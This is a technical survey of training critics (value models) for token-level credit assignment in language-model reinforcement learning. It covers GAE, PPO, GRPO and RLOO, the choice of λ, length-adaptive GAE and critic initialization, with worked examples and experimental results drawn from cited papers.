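# Training value models (critics) for token-level credit in language model reinforcement learning

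## What a critic estimates and why reinforcement learning uses one

Reinforcement learning trains a system by scoring its behaviour and making well-scored behaviour more likely. A language model writes a response to a prompt, a scoring procedure gives the whole response one number (the reward), and a training step adjusts the model's parameters to make high-reward responses more likely. Developers use reinforcement learning once the model already produces fluent text, to make it follow instructions or to improve its mathematics and programming.

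A response is a sequence of tokens (words or word fragments) that may run into the thousands, but the reward is a single number that arrives only at the end and doesn't show which tokens earned it. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (Schulman, Moritz and colleagues, 2015) presents value functions as a solution, because a value function estimates how good an action was before the delayed reward arrives. A critic, or value model, is a network that learns such a function. It takes an unfinished response and predicts the reward that the finished response will get. If the prediction drops sharply after one token, that token is a plausible cause of a low reward.

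Critics were a standard part of training the first language models that learned from human feedback. *Le Critique* (Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison, 2026) describes the typical critic as a copy of the language model with an added output that gives a single number. Many developers then moved to methods that compare several responses to the same prompt and need no critic. The best known is GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024 and used to train its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Interest in critics grew again in 2025 and 2026.

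### Prefixes, values and advantages

The theory treats the language model as a policy $\pi$, which gives each possible next token a probability. Generation starts from the prompt, $s_0 = x$. At each step the policy samples a token $a_t$ given the current prefix $s_t$, and appending that token produces the next prefix $s_{t+1}$. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (Han and Hu, 2026) writes this as a Markov decision process, the standard formal model of sequential choice. Appending a token has only one possible result, so all the randomness comes from the policy. The reward is zero until the policy emits the token that ends the response, when it equals the score $R$ of the whole response. Later rewards are not discounted.

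The value of a prefix is the reward to expect if the current policy carries on from there:

$$V(s_t) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[R \mid s_t\right]$$

With a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, this is simply the probability of success. Fixing the next token as well gives the state-action value $Q(s_t, a_t) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R \mid s_t, a_t]$, and the difference between the two is the advantage:

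$$A(s_t, a_t) = Q(s_t, a_t) - V(s_t)$$

The advantage measures how much better the chosen token is than the policy's average choice at that prefix. Since a prefix and a token together determine the next prefix, $Q(s_t, a_t)$ is the same number as $V(s_{t+1})$, and so

$$A(s_t, a_t) = V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

For the last token, the reward $R$ replaces $V(s_{t+1})$. *Trust the Critic More* (2026) also sets the value of a complete response to its score.

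Suppose a policy answers a sum in three tokens, and a checker gives a reward of 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The policy succeeds half the time from this prompt, so the value at the prompt is 0.5. The first token begins a sound approach and raises the value to 0.7. The second is a wrong sign, which lowers the value to 0.1. The third completes a wrong answer, and the reward is 0. Each token's credit is the change in value it causes, with the reward used as the value after the last token, so the credits are +0.2, −0.6 and −0.1. They add up to −0.5, which is the reward minus the value of the prompt. The credits add up to this difference for a response of any length because the intermediate values cancel.

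Two properties of these numbers are easy to miss. They belong to a particular policy: a stronger model would recover from the sign error more often, and the prefix worth 0.1 would be worth more. A critic that was accurate last week may therefore be wrong today, though nothing about the text has changed. They also depend on the alternatives the policy had. *The Cancellation Hypothesis in Critic-Free RL* (2026) works with a neighbouring quantity, the gap between taking a token and sampling a different one at the same prefix. Writing $Q_{\text{alt}}$ for the expected reward of the alternatives, and using the fact that $V$ averages over both cases, a line of algebra gives

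$$A(s_t, a_t) = \left(1 - \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\right)\left(Q(s_t, a_t) - Q_{\text{alt}}\right)$$

If a token raises the chance of success by 0.5 over its alternatives but the policy already picks it 99% of the time, its advantage is only 0.005. Most tokens in fluent text are similarly predictable, so even a perfect critic would give most tokens in a response very little credit.

### The policy gradient and why a baseline is harmless

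Training aims to raise the expected reward $J(\theta)$, where $\theta$ stands for the policy's parameters. The gradient of $J$, meaning the direction in which a small change of parameters raises it fastest, has a form that one can estimate from samples:

$$\nabla J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\left[\sum_t R \; \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\right]$$

Each $\nabla \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the direction in parameter space that makes the sampled token $a_t$ more likely after its prefix $s_t$, and the reward weights that direction. The resulting estimate of the policy gradient is correct on average but very noisy, because every token in a successful response gets the same weight whether it helped or hurt.

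The usual remedy is to subtract a baseline $b(s_t)$ from the reward. Any quantity will do if it depends only on the prefix and not on the token that follows, because its contribution averages to zero:

$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_\theta}\left[b(s_t)\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s_t)\right] = b(s_t)\sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s_t)\,\frac{\nabla \pi_\theta(a \mid s_t)}{\pi_\theta(a \mid s_t)} = b(s_t)\,\nabla \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s_t) = b(s_t)\,\nabla 1 = 0$$

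The probabilities of all possible next tokens sum to 1 whatever the parameters are, so the gradient of the sum is zero. The baseline's expected contribution to the policy gradient is the baseline multiplied by this gradient, so it is also zero.

A small example shows how subtracting a baseline affects noise. A policy chooses once between token A (reward 1) and token B (reward 0.8) with equal probability, and a single parameter controls the odds. Raising that parameter increases the log-probability of A at a rate of 0.5 and lowers that of B at the same rate. Sampling A yields an update of 1 × 0.5 = +0.5, and sampling B yields 0.8 × (−0.5) = −0.4. The mean is +0.05, which correctly favours A, but half of all samples point the wrong way. If we subtract 0.9, the value of the prefix, from each reward, A yields 0.1 × 0.5 = +0.05 and B yields (−0.1) × (−0.5) = +0.05, so every sample equals the mean.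 A poorly chosen baseline of −1 gives +1.0 and −0.9, which has the same mean but about twice the spread of using no baseline.

Using the value as the baseline gives each token the weight $R - V(s_t)$, whose average, given the token, is exactly the advantage. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues say that weighting by the true advantage gives "almost the lowest possible variance". Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, make the slightly stronger claim that the value is the optimal baseline.

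The proof also shows what information a baseline may use. According to Venkatraman and colleagues, extra information is safe at each token if, given the prefix, it is independent of the token the policy is about to choose. The baseline can therefore use a reference answer, or other responses to the same prompt and their rewards, but not the rest of the same response or that response's reward, because the current token influences both.

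How much harm a poor critic does depends on how the training algorithm uses it. If it serves only as a baseline, it adds noise but leaves the gradient correct on average. It does more harm when its prediction for the next prefix replaces the observed reward, as in $V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues show that this one-step credit is unbiased when $V$ is the true value function and biased otherwise. They consider bias worse than noise because it can make an algorithm converge to a poor solution even with unlimited samples. Their generalized advantage estimation (GAE) can be adjusted between these two uses of the critic.

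### PPO and the models around the policy

Sampling responses is expensive, and developers would like to take several training steps on each batch. After the first step, though, the policy is no longer the one that wrote the responses. PPO (proximal policy optimization), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, proposed for robotics and games, handles this with the ratio $r_t(\theta) = \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t) / \pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)$ between a token's probability now and its probability at sampling time. Training maximizes

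$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_t\left[\min\left(r_t(\theta)\,\hat{A}_t,\; \text{clip}\left(r_t(\theta),\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon\right)\hat{A}_t\right)\right]$$

where $\hat{A}_t$ is the estimated advantage and $\epsilon$ is a small number such as 0.2. Take the sign error from the example, with its advantage of −0.6, and suppose the policy originally gave it a probability of 0.30. The objective improves as that probability falls to 0.24, a ratio of 0.8. Below that, the clipped term is constant and there is no further gain from pushing. If the probability has instead drifted up to 0.45, the unclipped term is −0.9 and the clipped one −0.72. The minimum keeps −0.9, so the pressure to correct the mistake remains in full.

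Schulman, Wolski and colleagues compared methods on seven simulated robotics tasks, using a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1. The average score was 0.82 with clipping at $\epsilon = 0.2$, and −0.39 with neither clipping nor a penalty on large updates. One task made the second average negative. The experiment is good evidence that unconstrained reuse of data can wreck a policy, but the policies were networks with two layers of 64 units, so it provides little evidence about the best setting for a language model.

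The baseline proof assumes that the tokens come from the policy under training, or that exact ratios correct for the difference. Han and Hu show that once an algorithm clips or truncates the ratios, adding a constant to every reward changes the expected gradient, because the terms that summed to zero in the proof no longer do.

*A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes four networks used when PPO trains on human preferences. The policy is the model developers want to improve, and it writes the responses. The reference policy is a frozen copy from before reinforcement learning, used to keep the policy from drifting too far. The reward model, also frozen, scores complete responses. The critic predicts that score from incomplete responses and trains alongside the policy. People often confuse the reward model with the critic because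 both read text and output a number, but the reward model sets the standard for a good response, and the critic predicts how well the current policy will meet it.

The anchor works through a small charge on every token, the KL penalty (after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another):

$$r_t = -\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

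The last token receives the reward model's score in addition to its penalty. Because the penalty also gives earlier tokens a reward, the credit for a token becomes $r_t + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$, where the value now includes future penalties. GRPO applies the penalty separately, outside the advantage. Some recent recipes drop it, including those of Mistral's Magistral and the open model OLMo 3, according to Wang and colleagues.

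The critic's estimates also depend on where the reward comes from. For a preference reward, people choose between pairs of responses, and developers fit a reward model so that the difference between two scores predicts which response people prefer. Only differences count, so the scores have no natural zero and no fixed range. The reward model can also be wrong in ways that the policy learns to exploit. Wang and colleagues describe an Anthropic experiment that split the preference data in half, trained a reward model on each half and optimized policies against one of them. The two models' scores agreed early in training and diverged at high reward. A critic trained on such scores learns to predict the reward model's errors as well as its accurate scores.

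A verifier reward comes from a check, such as whether the final answer matches the known one or the code passes its unit tests, so it needs no reward model. When the check returns only right or wrong, the critic's target is the probability that the response is right.

### One credit per response or one per token

A baseline does not have to come from a network. For each prompt, GRPO and a closely related method, RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out), sample a group of $G$ responses with rewards $R_1, \dots, R_G$ and use the group's own average:

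$$A_i^{\text{GRPO}} = R_i - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} R_j \qquad\qquad A_i^{\text{RLOO}} = R_i - \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \neq i} R_j$$

The original form of GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which the formula here omits. RLOO excludes the response's own reward from its baseline, so it meets the independence condition exactly. GRPO's mean includes that reward, but this only makes its advantage $(G-1)/G$ times RLOO's, or 7/8 for a group of eight. Han and Hu note that in practice this constant factor can be absorbed into the learning rate.

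GRPO removes the critic, which is typically as large as the policy, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). This cuts the number of model copies in memory from three to two, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). But GRPO loses token-level resolution because, as *ARCA* (2026) describes it, the method applies a single number uniformly to all the tokens of a response.

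In the running example, suppose the group average is 0.5. This average estimates the value of the prompt, since the expected leave-one-out baseline equals that value.

| Token | Value before | Value after | Credit from true values | Credit from group baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound opening | 0.5 | 0.7 | +0.2 | −0.5 |
| Sign error | 0.7 | 0.1 | −0.6 | −0.5 |
| Final token | 0.1 | 0 (reward) | −0.1 | −0.5 |

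In a failed response, the group method gives the sound opening the same penalty as the mistake. This adds noise but no systematic error, because the opening also occurs in responses that succeed. Responses that begin this way get +0.5 in 70% of cases and −0.5 in the other 30%, which averages to the opening's true advantage of +0.2. The sign error averages −0.4 instead of its true advantage of −0.6, but the 0.2 difference depends only on the prefix before the error. The baseline proof shows that the contribution of such a term to the gradient averages to zero over the tokens the policy might have written there.

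The group credit on the opening has a standard deviation of about 0.46 around its mean of 0.2, so averaging would need roughly twenty responses through that same opening to distinguish the mean from zero with any confidence. Long responses to the same prompt seldom share more than a short prefix, so the averaging has to happen across different prompts, inside the policy's parameters. Group credit is also zero when every response in a group gets the same reward. If the policy solves a problem one time in ten, all eight attempts in a group fail about 43% of the time, and the policy learns nothing from that group. A good critic could still find a promising step in those failures.

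This assumes the critic predicts the true values, which are unknown in practice. Suppose the critic had learned only that the model solves this prompt half the time, and so predicted 0.5 at every prefix in the example. The differences between successive predictions would then be 0 for the opening, 0 for the sign error and −0.5 for the final token, so the final token would get all the blame for the earlier sign error.

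## From value predictions to token advantages

The critic that predicted 0.5 at every prefix assigned the whole failure to the last token, while group credit spread it evenly over all three tokens. Generalized advantage estimation (GAE) can produce either assignment, or one in between, depending on a single parameter, $\lambda$. Most recipes that train a critic for a language model use GAE to compute token credit.

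### Building the estimator

Take a response of $T$ tokens, $a_0$ to $a_{T-1}$, and let $V$ now stand for the critic's prediction, which may be wrong. The building block is the temporal-difference residual, the change in prediction that one token causes:

$$\delta_t = V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

As before, the reward $R$ takes the place of $V(s_{t+1})$ for the last token. If we add up the residuals of $k$ consecutive tokens, the predictions in between cancel:

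$$\hat{A}_t^{(k)} = \delta_t + \delta_{t+1} + \dots + \delta_{t+k-1} = V(s_{t+k}) - V(s_t)$$

Another way to estimate the advantage of token $a_t$ is to let the policy write $k$ tokens, starting with $a_t$, and subtract $V(s_t)$ from the critic's prediction at that point, which gives $V(s_{t+k}) - V(s_t)$. With $n = T - t$ tokens left including $a_t$, the longest such estimate has $k = n$ and uses the observed reward instead of a later prediction, which gives $R - V(s_t)$. Short estimates depend heavily on the critic, while long ones are noisier because they include the random effects of the tokens sampled after $a_t$.

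GAE averages all of them, with weights that shrink by a factor $\lambda$ (between 0 and 1) for each extra token. The longest estimate receives whatever weight remains, so the weights sum to one:

$$\hat{A}_t = (1-\lambda)\sum_{k=1}^{n-1}\lambda^{k-1}\hat{A}_t^{(k)} + \lambda^{n-1}\hat{A}_t^{(n)}$$

To simplify this, count how often each residual occurs. The residual $\delta_{t+l}$ is part of every estimate with $k \geq l+1$, so its total weight is $(1-\lambda)(\lambda^{l} + \dots + \lambda^{n-2}) + \lambda^{n-1}$. The bracketed series comes to $\lambda^l - \lambda^{n-1}$ after multiplication by $1-\lambda$, which leaves exactly $\lambda^l$. So

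$$\hat{A}_t = \sum_{l=0}^{n-1}\lambda^l\,\delta_{t+l}$$

A single pass from the last token to the first computes every advantage, because $\hat{A}_t = \delta_t + \lambda \hat{A}_{t+1}$. At $\lambda = 0$, the advantage is the token's own residual, $V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$. At $\lambda = 1$, it is $R - V(s_t)$, the observed reward minus a baseline.

If the critic predicts the true values in the three-token example exactly (0.5, 0.7 and 0.1, then a reward of 0), the credits are:

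| Token | Residual | $\lambda = 0$ | $\lambda = 0.5$ | $\lambda = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound opening | +0.2 | +0.2 | −0.125 | −0.5 |
| Sign error | −0.6 | −0.6 | −0.65 | −0.7 |
| Final token | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

The entry −0.125 is 0.2 + 0.5 × (−0.6) + 0.25 × (−0.1). It is negative even though the opening was a good move because of noise from this particular response. The true value of a prefix is the average of the values that can follow it, so every later residual averages to zero over the tokens the policy might have written. Across many responses with this opening, its mean credit is therefore +0.2 at any $\lambda$, but the spread depends on $\lambda$. The standard deviation is 0.46 at $\lambda = 1$, the same as for group credit, at most 0.23 at $\lambda = 0.5$, and 0 at $\lambda = 0$. With a perfect critic, there would be no reason to use any $\lambda$ other than 0.

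Schulman and colleagues also interpret the formula as reward shaping, which adds to each step's reward the change in some function of the state. Shaping leaves the true advantages unchanged, whatever the function. Here the function is the critic, and shaping turns one reward at the end into small rewards along the response, which are the residuals. $\lambda$ then discounts residuals according to their distance from the token. If the critic is good, a token's consequences already appear in its own residual, and the discount removes mostly noise. If the critic is flat, the entire reward still sits at the last token, and the discount shrinks the credit that early tokens receive.

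The original method also has a discount $\gamma$ on the rewards. Schulman and colleagues point out that $\gamma < 1$ biases the gradient no matter how accurate the critic is. Language model recipes usually set $\gamma$ to 1 and control the bias-variance trade-off with $\lambda$ alone.

### How critic error reaches the policy

Writing GAE in terms of predictions instead of residuals makes the role of the critic easier to see:

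$$\hat{A}_t = \lambda^{n-1} R + (1-\lambda)\sum_{k=1}^{n-1}\lambda^{k-1}V(s_{t+k}) - V(s_t)$$

The subtracted $V(s_t)$ is an ordinary baseline, so any error in it averages out of the gradient. This does not hold for the predictions inside the sum, because the prefixes $s_{t+1}, s_{t+2}, \dots$ all contain the token $a_t$. Their errors can differ from one candidate token to the next, and the policy learns to prefer tokens whose continuations the critic overrates. The sum is multiplied by $(1-\lambda)$, so these errors enter the update whenever $\lambda < 1$. Schulman and colleagues give the general condition for avoiding this bias, which is that the advantage estimate without its baseline must be an unbiased estimate of the state-action value $Q$.

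Suppose the critic is exact everywhere except after the sound opening, where it predicts 0.4 instead of 0.7. That prediction has weight $1-\lambda$ in the opening's credit, so the average credit becomes $0.2 - 0.3(1-\lambda)$. This is +0.2 at $\lambda = 1$ and +0.05 at $\lambda = 0.5$. At $\lambda = 0$ the credit is −0.1 in every response with that opening, so the policy would steadily unlearn a good opening however many samples it trained on. The flat critic does less harm. Its average credit for the opening is $0.2\lambda^2$, which has the right sign but shrinks as $\lambda$ decreases, and shrinks much more in a longer response.

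*To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect directly on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. It estimated the true policy gradient from about two million trajectories and compared that gradient's direction with each estimator's average direction. From update 500 to update 5,000, every estimator that bootstrapped from the critic pointed further from the true gradient than the critic-free group baseline did, and the most heavily bootstrapped one moved further away as training went on. But the critic's estimates were less noisy in 66 of 90 comparisons. The networks were small and the episodes had at most 200 actions, so the size of the effect may not carry over to language models, though the mechanism is the same.

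### The claim that any value function will do

*What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (Yuan, Yue et al., 2025) proposes decoupled GAE, which uses two different values of $\lambda$. $\lambda_{\text{policy}}$ sets the weights in the policy's advantages, and $\lambda_{\text{critic}}$ sets the weights in the target that the critic learns to predict. The paper sets $\lambda_{\text{critic}}$ to 1 so that the critic learns from the observed reward. Decoupled GAE and a pretraining phase for the critic together make up the paper's method, VC-PPO (value-calibrated PPO).

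To justify the split, they argue that "an arbitrary value function does not introduce additional bias" to the policy gradient, but this holds in general only at $\lambda_{\text{policy}} = 1$, where later predictions have no weight. Their derivation rewrites GAE as a weighted mix of multi-step returns minus $V(s_t)$, as above, and correctly drops $V(s_t)$ because it is a baseline. But each remaining return, except the one that runs to the end of the response, ends with a prediction from the same arbitrary function, which can bias the gradient. With the critic that predicted 0.4 after the sound opening, this mistake still contributes −0.15 at $\lambda = 0.5$ after the baseline is dropped.

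A weaker reading of "additional", that a mismatch between the two values of $\lambda$ does no harm of its own, is defensible. The true value function of a policy does not depend on $\lambda$, so critics trained with $\lambda_{\text{critic}} = 1$ and $\lambda_{\text{critic}} = 0.95$ estimate the same quantity, and GAE does not require the two values to match. The bias in the policy update then depends on how accurate the critic is. Decoupling is sensible mainly because it may produce a more accurate critic, rather than because of baseline invariance.

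*Best Practice Critic Optimization* (Qi, Zhou and Lee, 2026) states that when $\lambda < 1$, the critic's errors bias the advantage estimate relative to $\lambda = 1$ unless the critic is exact at every visited prefix. In one of the paper's tests, lowering $\lambda$ from 1 to 0.99 destabilized a run that had been stable.

### How the reward fades in a long response

The reward enters a token's advantage through the last residual, which has weight $\lambda^m$ for a token with $m$ tokens after it. At $\lambda = 0.95$, the weight halves about every 14 tokens. It is 0.006 after 100 tokens and about $5 \times 10^{-23}$ after 1,000. Yuan and colleagues trace the 0.95 default to simulated robotics and Atari games, where rewards arrive throughout an episode and their sum is very noisy. A reasoning model gets a single reward at the end, so at this default nearly all the credit for its early tokens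 comes from differences between the critic's predictions.

Whether that is a problem depends on the critic, and VC-PPO's experiments give some evidence. Yuan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 32B, an open model, after a short fine-tuning on a few dozen examples that taught it to separate its thinking from its answer. The training problems came from past rounds of the AIME, an American mathematics competition, plus some hard constructed problems. A right answer earned +1 and a wrong one −1. With an 8,000-token context and $\lambda_{\text{critic}}$ fixed at 1, they varied only $\lambda_{\text{policy}}$:

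| $\lambda_{\text{policy}}$ | Tokens for the reward's weight to halve | AIME, one attempt | AIME, 32 attempts | GPQA (science questions) | CodeForces (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7 | 34.3 | 70.0 | 48.1 | 11.7 |
| 0.95 | 14 | 41.3 | 73.3 | 48.7 | 12.8 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 41.9 | 76.7 | 48.3 | 11.4 |
| 1.0 | never | 29.4 | 66.7 | 46.9 | 8.4 |

Yuan and colleagues recommend a value from 0.95 up to but not including 1 for the policy. They conclude that the critic can use 1 because noise harms its regression less than it harms the policy update. The drop of 12.5 points on AIME between 0.99 and 1.0 is large enough to take seriously, but the 0.6-point difference between 0.95 and 0.99 is too small to interpret with one score per setting and no measure of spread between runs.

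$\lambda = 0.99$ behaves like 0.95 rather than 1.0 because it gives the reward almost no weight over most of a long response. In an 8,000-token response, the reward's weight in the first token's advantage is about $10^{-35}$. All three settings below 1 therefore compute the advantages of most tokens from the critic alone, while $\lambda = 1$ uses the critic only as a baseline. The sweep doesn't test values between 0.99 and 1, such as 0.9999, where the reward's weight would halve roughly every 7,000 tokens.

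There are two possible explanations for why the lower settings performed best. The critic's predictions may have tracked real progress within a response, which made them useful for assigning credit to early tokens. Or the lower settings may have weakened the early tokens' influence and concentrated learning near the end, where the reward still counts, which reduces noise even if the critic's predictions carry little information. The sweep can't distinguish between these explanations.

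Yuan and colleagues also report an ablation that removes decoupled GAE from the full method. The ablated run probably used $\lambda = 1$ for both policy and critic, rather than their baseline of 0.95, because its first three scores (29.4, 66.7 and 46.9) equal those in the $\lambda_{\text{policy}} = 1.0$ row. Only the CodeForces score differs (9.9 against 8.4). If the run did use $\lambda = 1$ for both, the gap between its 29.4 and the full method's 41.9 measures what bootstrapping adds to the policy's advantages when the critic already learns from observed rewards. The ablation then does not test a critic that learns from a target in which the reward has decayed, although that decay was the main argument for decoupling. The full method's scores (41.9, 76.6, 48.6 and 11.4) are also closer to those of the 0.99 setting than to those of the 0.95 named in the experimental setup, which raises a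 smaller doubt about the $\lambda$ used there.

### Matching lambda to the length of the response

Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025) argued in *VAPO* that no fixed $\lambda$ suits a batch that mixes short and very long responses. Noise dominates the estimates for short responses, while the critic's errors dominate those for long ones. Their length-adaptive GAE sets $\lambda_{\text{policy}}$ for each response according to its length.

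The derivation starts from the sum of the weights. Over a long response, $1 + \lambda + \lambda^2 + \dots$ approaches $1/(1-\lambda)$, which one can think of as the number of tokens whose residuals effectively count towards a token's credit. At $\lambda = 0.95$ this window is 20 tokens whatever the length of the response. Length-adaptive GAE makes the window a fixed fraction $\alpha$ of the length $L$:

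$$\frac{1}{1-\lambda_{\text{policy}}} = \alpha L \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \lambda_{\text{policy}} = 1 - \frac{1}{\alpha L}$$

*VAPO* sets $\alpha = 0.05$. A response of 100 tokens then has a window of 5 tokens and $\lambda = 0.8$. At 400 tokens the window is 20 and $\lambda = 0.95$, the old default. At 8,000 tokens the window is 400 and $\lambda = 0.9975$.

The rule also fixes how much the reward counts for the first token. That weight is $\lambda^{L-1}$, and for a long response $(1 - 1/(\alpha L))^{L}$ approaches $e^{-1/\alpha}$, in which the length no longer appears:

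| $\alpha$ | $\lambda$ at 100 tokens | $\lambda$ at 400 tokens | $\lambda$ at 8,000 tokens | Reward's weight on the first token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.9975 | $2 \times 10^{-9}$ |
| 0.4 | 0.975 | 0.994 | 0.9997 | 0.08 |
| 1.5 | 0.993 | 0.998 | 0.99992 | 0.51 |

*VAPO* motivates the method by noting that $0.95^{100} \approx 0.006$ is effectively zero, yet in the first row, at $\alpha = 0.05$, the reward gets a far smaller weight than that at the first token of every response. The reward does reach a larger share of the response. In an 8,000-token response, its weight stays above 0.006 for about the last 2,000 tokens, compared with the last 100 under a fixed $\lambda$ of 0.95. Roughly the first 6,000 tokens still depend on the critic.

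Later recipes rely much more on the observed reward. Qi and colleagues use $\alpha = 0.4$. In *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Hou, Li and colleagues (2026) use $\alpha = 1.5$ for responses of up to 128,000 tokens, and *Li²SAO* (2026) uses the same value. All three keep $\lambda_{\text{critic}}$ at 1. Venkatraman and colleagues set both $\lambda$ values to 1, the maximum, arguing that low values introduce bias and that language model training should generally avoid them.

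At $\alpha = 0.05$, the formula gives $\lambda = 0$ for a response of 20 tokens and a negative $\lambda$ for a shorter one. The recipe in *Li²SAO* therefore clamps $\lambda$ to the range from 0 to 1.

The evidence that the rule helps comes from a few experiments of varying quality. In *VAPO*, also on Qwen2.5 32B, the full method scored 60 on AIME 2024, and the version without length-adaptive GAE scored 45. This gap is much larger than the variation across three repeated runs of the full method, which all peaked at 60 or 61. But the rule both raises $\lambda$ for long responses and makes it vary with length, and the comparison doesn't separate the two effects. The ablation table has no run with a fixed value such as 0.9975, which would show how much the adaptation itself contributes.

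On a small set of problems, Qi and colleagues found that $\alpha = 0.4$ trained faster than $\lambda = 1$ and overfitted less than a fixed $\lambda = 0.99$. On the control tasks of Wei and colleagues, $\alpha = 1.5$ and $\lambda = 1$ scored within 0.004 of each other at every batch size, on a scale from 0 to 1. This small difference is unsurprising because at $\alpha = 1.5$ every token already gives the observed reward at least half of the weight. It is also consistent with the large drop in VC-PPO's sweep, because in an 8,000-token response a fixed $\lambda = 0.99$ corresponds to $\alpha = 0.0125$, which is much further from $\lambda = 1$ than $\alpha = 1.5$ is.

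Unlike a fixed $\lambda$, length-adaptive GAE can bias token credit even when the critic is exact. An exact critic is guaranteed to give unbiased credit at any $\lambda$ chosen in advance, but here $\lambda$ depends on the response's final length, which is often correlated with success. Suppose a token's credit includes a decisive choice 20 tokens later that moves the value from 0.5 to either 1 or 0 with equal odds, and that successful responses end after 100 tokens and failed ones after 400. At $\alpha = 0.05$, the success contributes 0.5 × $0.8^{20}$, or about +0.006, and the failure contributes −0.5 × $0.95^{20}$, or about −0.18, so the average is about −0.09 instead of zero. The part of this bias that is the same for every candidate token at the prefix drops out as a baseline would, but a token that makes long failures more likely still gets an extra penalty. At $\alpha = 1.5$, the average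 is only about −0.02, which is another small argument for larger values of $\alpha$.

### Responses with tool output in the middle

An agent's response alternates between text the model writes and text a tool returns, such as a program's output. The policy didn't choose the returned text, so it should get no credit for those tokens, and Hou and colleagues leave them out of the recursion. The residual for the last token of one turn is the critic's prediction at the start of the model's next turn minus its prediction at that last token, and $\lambda$ applies once across the gap. A 2,000-token error log therefore doesn't reduce the reward's weight on the command that produced it.

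This filters out only part of the randomness of the environment's feedback, though Hou and colleagues say it filters that randomness out. The prediction at the start of the next turn still reflects what the tool returned, so a lucky search result raises the predicted value, and the final token of the query is credited with the increase. With an accurate critic, such gains and losses average out over repeated queries, but they remain noise in any one response.

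Hou and colleagues also tried assigning a single credit to each turn, with $\lambda$ set by the number of turns instead of the number of tokens. After 400 training steps on mathematics problems with a Python tool, token-level credit scored 89.8% on AIME 2025. Taking the turn's value from its last token scored 87.3%, and averaging the predictions over the turn scored 85.8%. On BeyondAIME, a harder set, the three methods scored 66.8%, 62.8% and 60.5%, respectively. They attribute the gap to the finer signal that token-level training gives both networks. In at least the last-token variant, however, the critic also learned from only one token per turn, so a weaker critic may explain some of the lower score.

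## Initializing and pretraining the critic

When $\lambda$ is below 1, the critic's errors can bias the policy update. These errors are usually largest at the start of training, when the critic has seen few responses and rewards. Their size depends on the critic's initial weights and on whether developers train it before updating the policy.

### Where the starting weights come from

A critic is a language model whose final layer, called a scalar head, outputs one number for each prefix. Developers can initialize the critic by copying the reward model, which already has a scalar head. They can also copy the policy and replace the layer that outputs token probabilities with a new scalar head, but the new head's random weights make the critic's first predictions meaningless. Using a separate, smaller language model with a new head takes less compute.

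Early systems that learned from human preferences initialized the critic from the reward model. InstructGPT, described in OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), used a single reward model of 6 billion parameters for policies of every size. Reward models of 175 billion parameters might have predicted preferences better, but their training was less stable, which made them worse starting points for the critic. A reward model and critic of that size would also have needed far more compute.

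*The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024), a reproduction of OpenAI's earlier work on summarizing Reddit posts, uses the same starting point because it improves the first policy updates. Reward model training adjusts only the score at the token that ends the response, and in this reproduction the scores at earlier tokens were almost always negative, whichever model had written the text. The critic starts with these scores as its value predictions. Training still worked well, and a GPT model acting as judge preferred the best policy's summaries nearly 80% of the time. However, the summaries were only about 50 tokens long, so even at $\lambda = 0.95$ the reward still had a weight of about 0.07 in the first token's advantage.

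*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) calls the reward model an imperfect starting point for the critic, because a critic must judge every step and a reward model judges only the whole response. Its experiments, on a 7-billion-parameter Chinese dialogue model, compared a critic copied from the reward model with one copied from the supervised fine-tuned model (trained on example responses) that the policy also started from. The final results were similar, and the runs differed only in how stable their metrics were early on. Training the critic alone before PPO made the run steadier, and the paper recommends this instead of the usual gradual increase in the learning rate.

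The *InternLM2 Technical Report* (2024), on an open Chinese language model, found a larger difference. InternLM2's developers initialized the critic from the reward model, without its head, and trained it for 50 iterations while the policy stayed frozen. This critic had a higher loss than one initialized from the supervised model for the first few iterations of PPO. After about 20 iterations, its loss was consistently lower and the policy earned higher rewards. The advantage is plausible when the reward is a preference score, because a critic that already represents the features the reward model uses has less to learn.

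That reason doesn't apply when the reward comes from a verifier, because developers then don't need to train a reward model. The natural choice is then to start from a general language model. Qi and colleagues did so even with rewards from a judge that used a written rubric, starting both the policy and the critic from the same 4-billion-parameter base model. Fine-tuning the critic beforehand may also make little difference. In *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026), a critic that reasons in text before it predicts reached a mean squared error of 0.056 when it started directly from the base model and 0.051 when it went through a supervised stage first.

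A critic can be very inaccurate before any training. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Critic*, tracked explained variance, the share of the variation in the target that the critic's predictions account for:

$$\text{EV} = 1 - \frac{\text{Var}(R - V)}{\text{Var}(R)}$$

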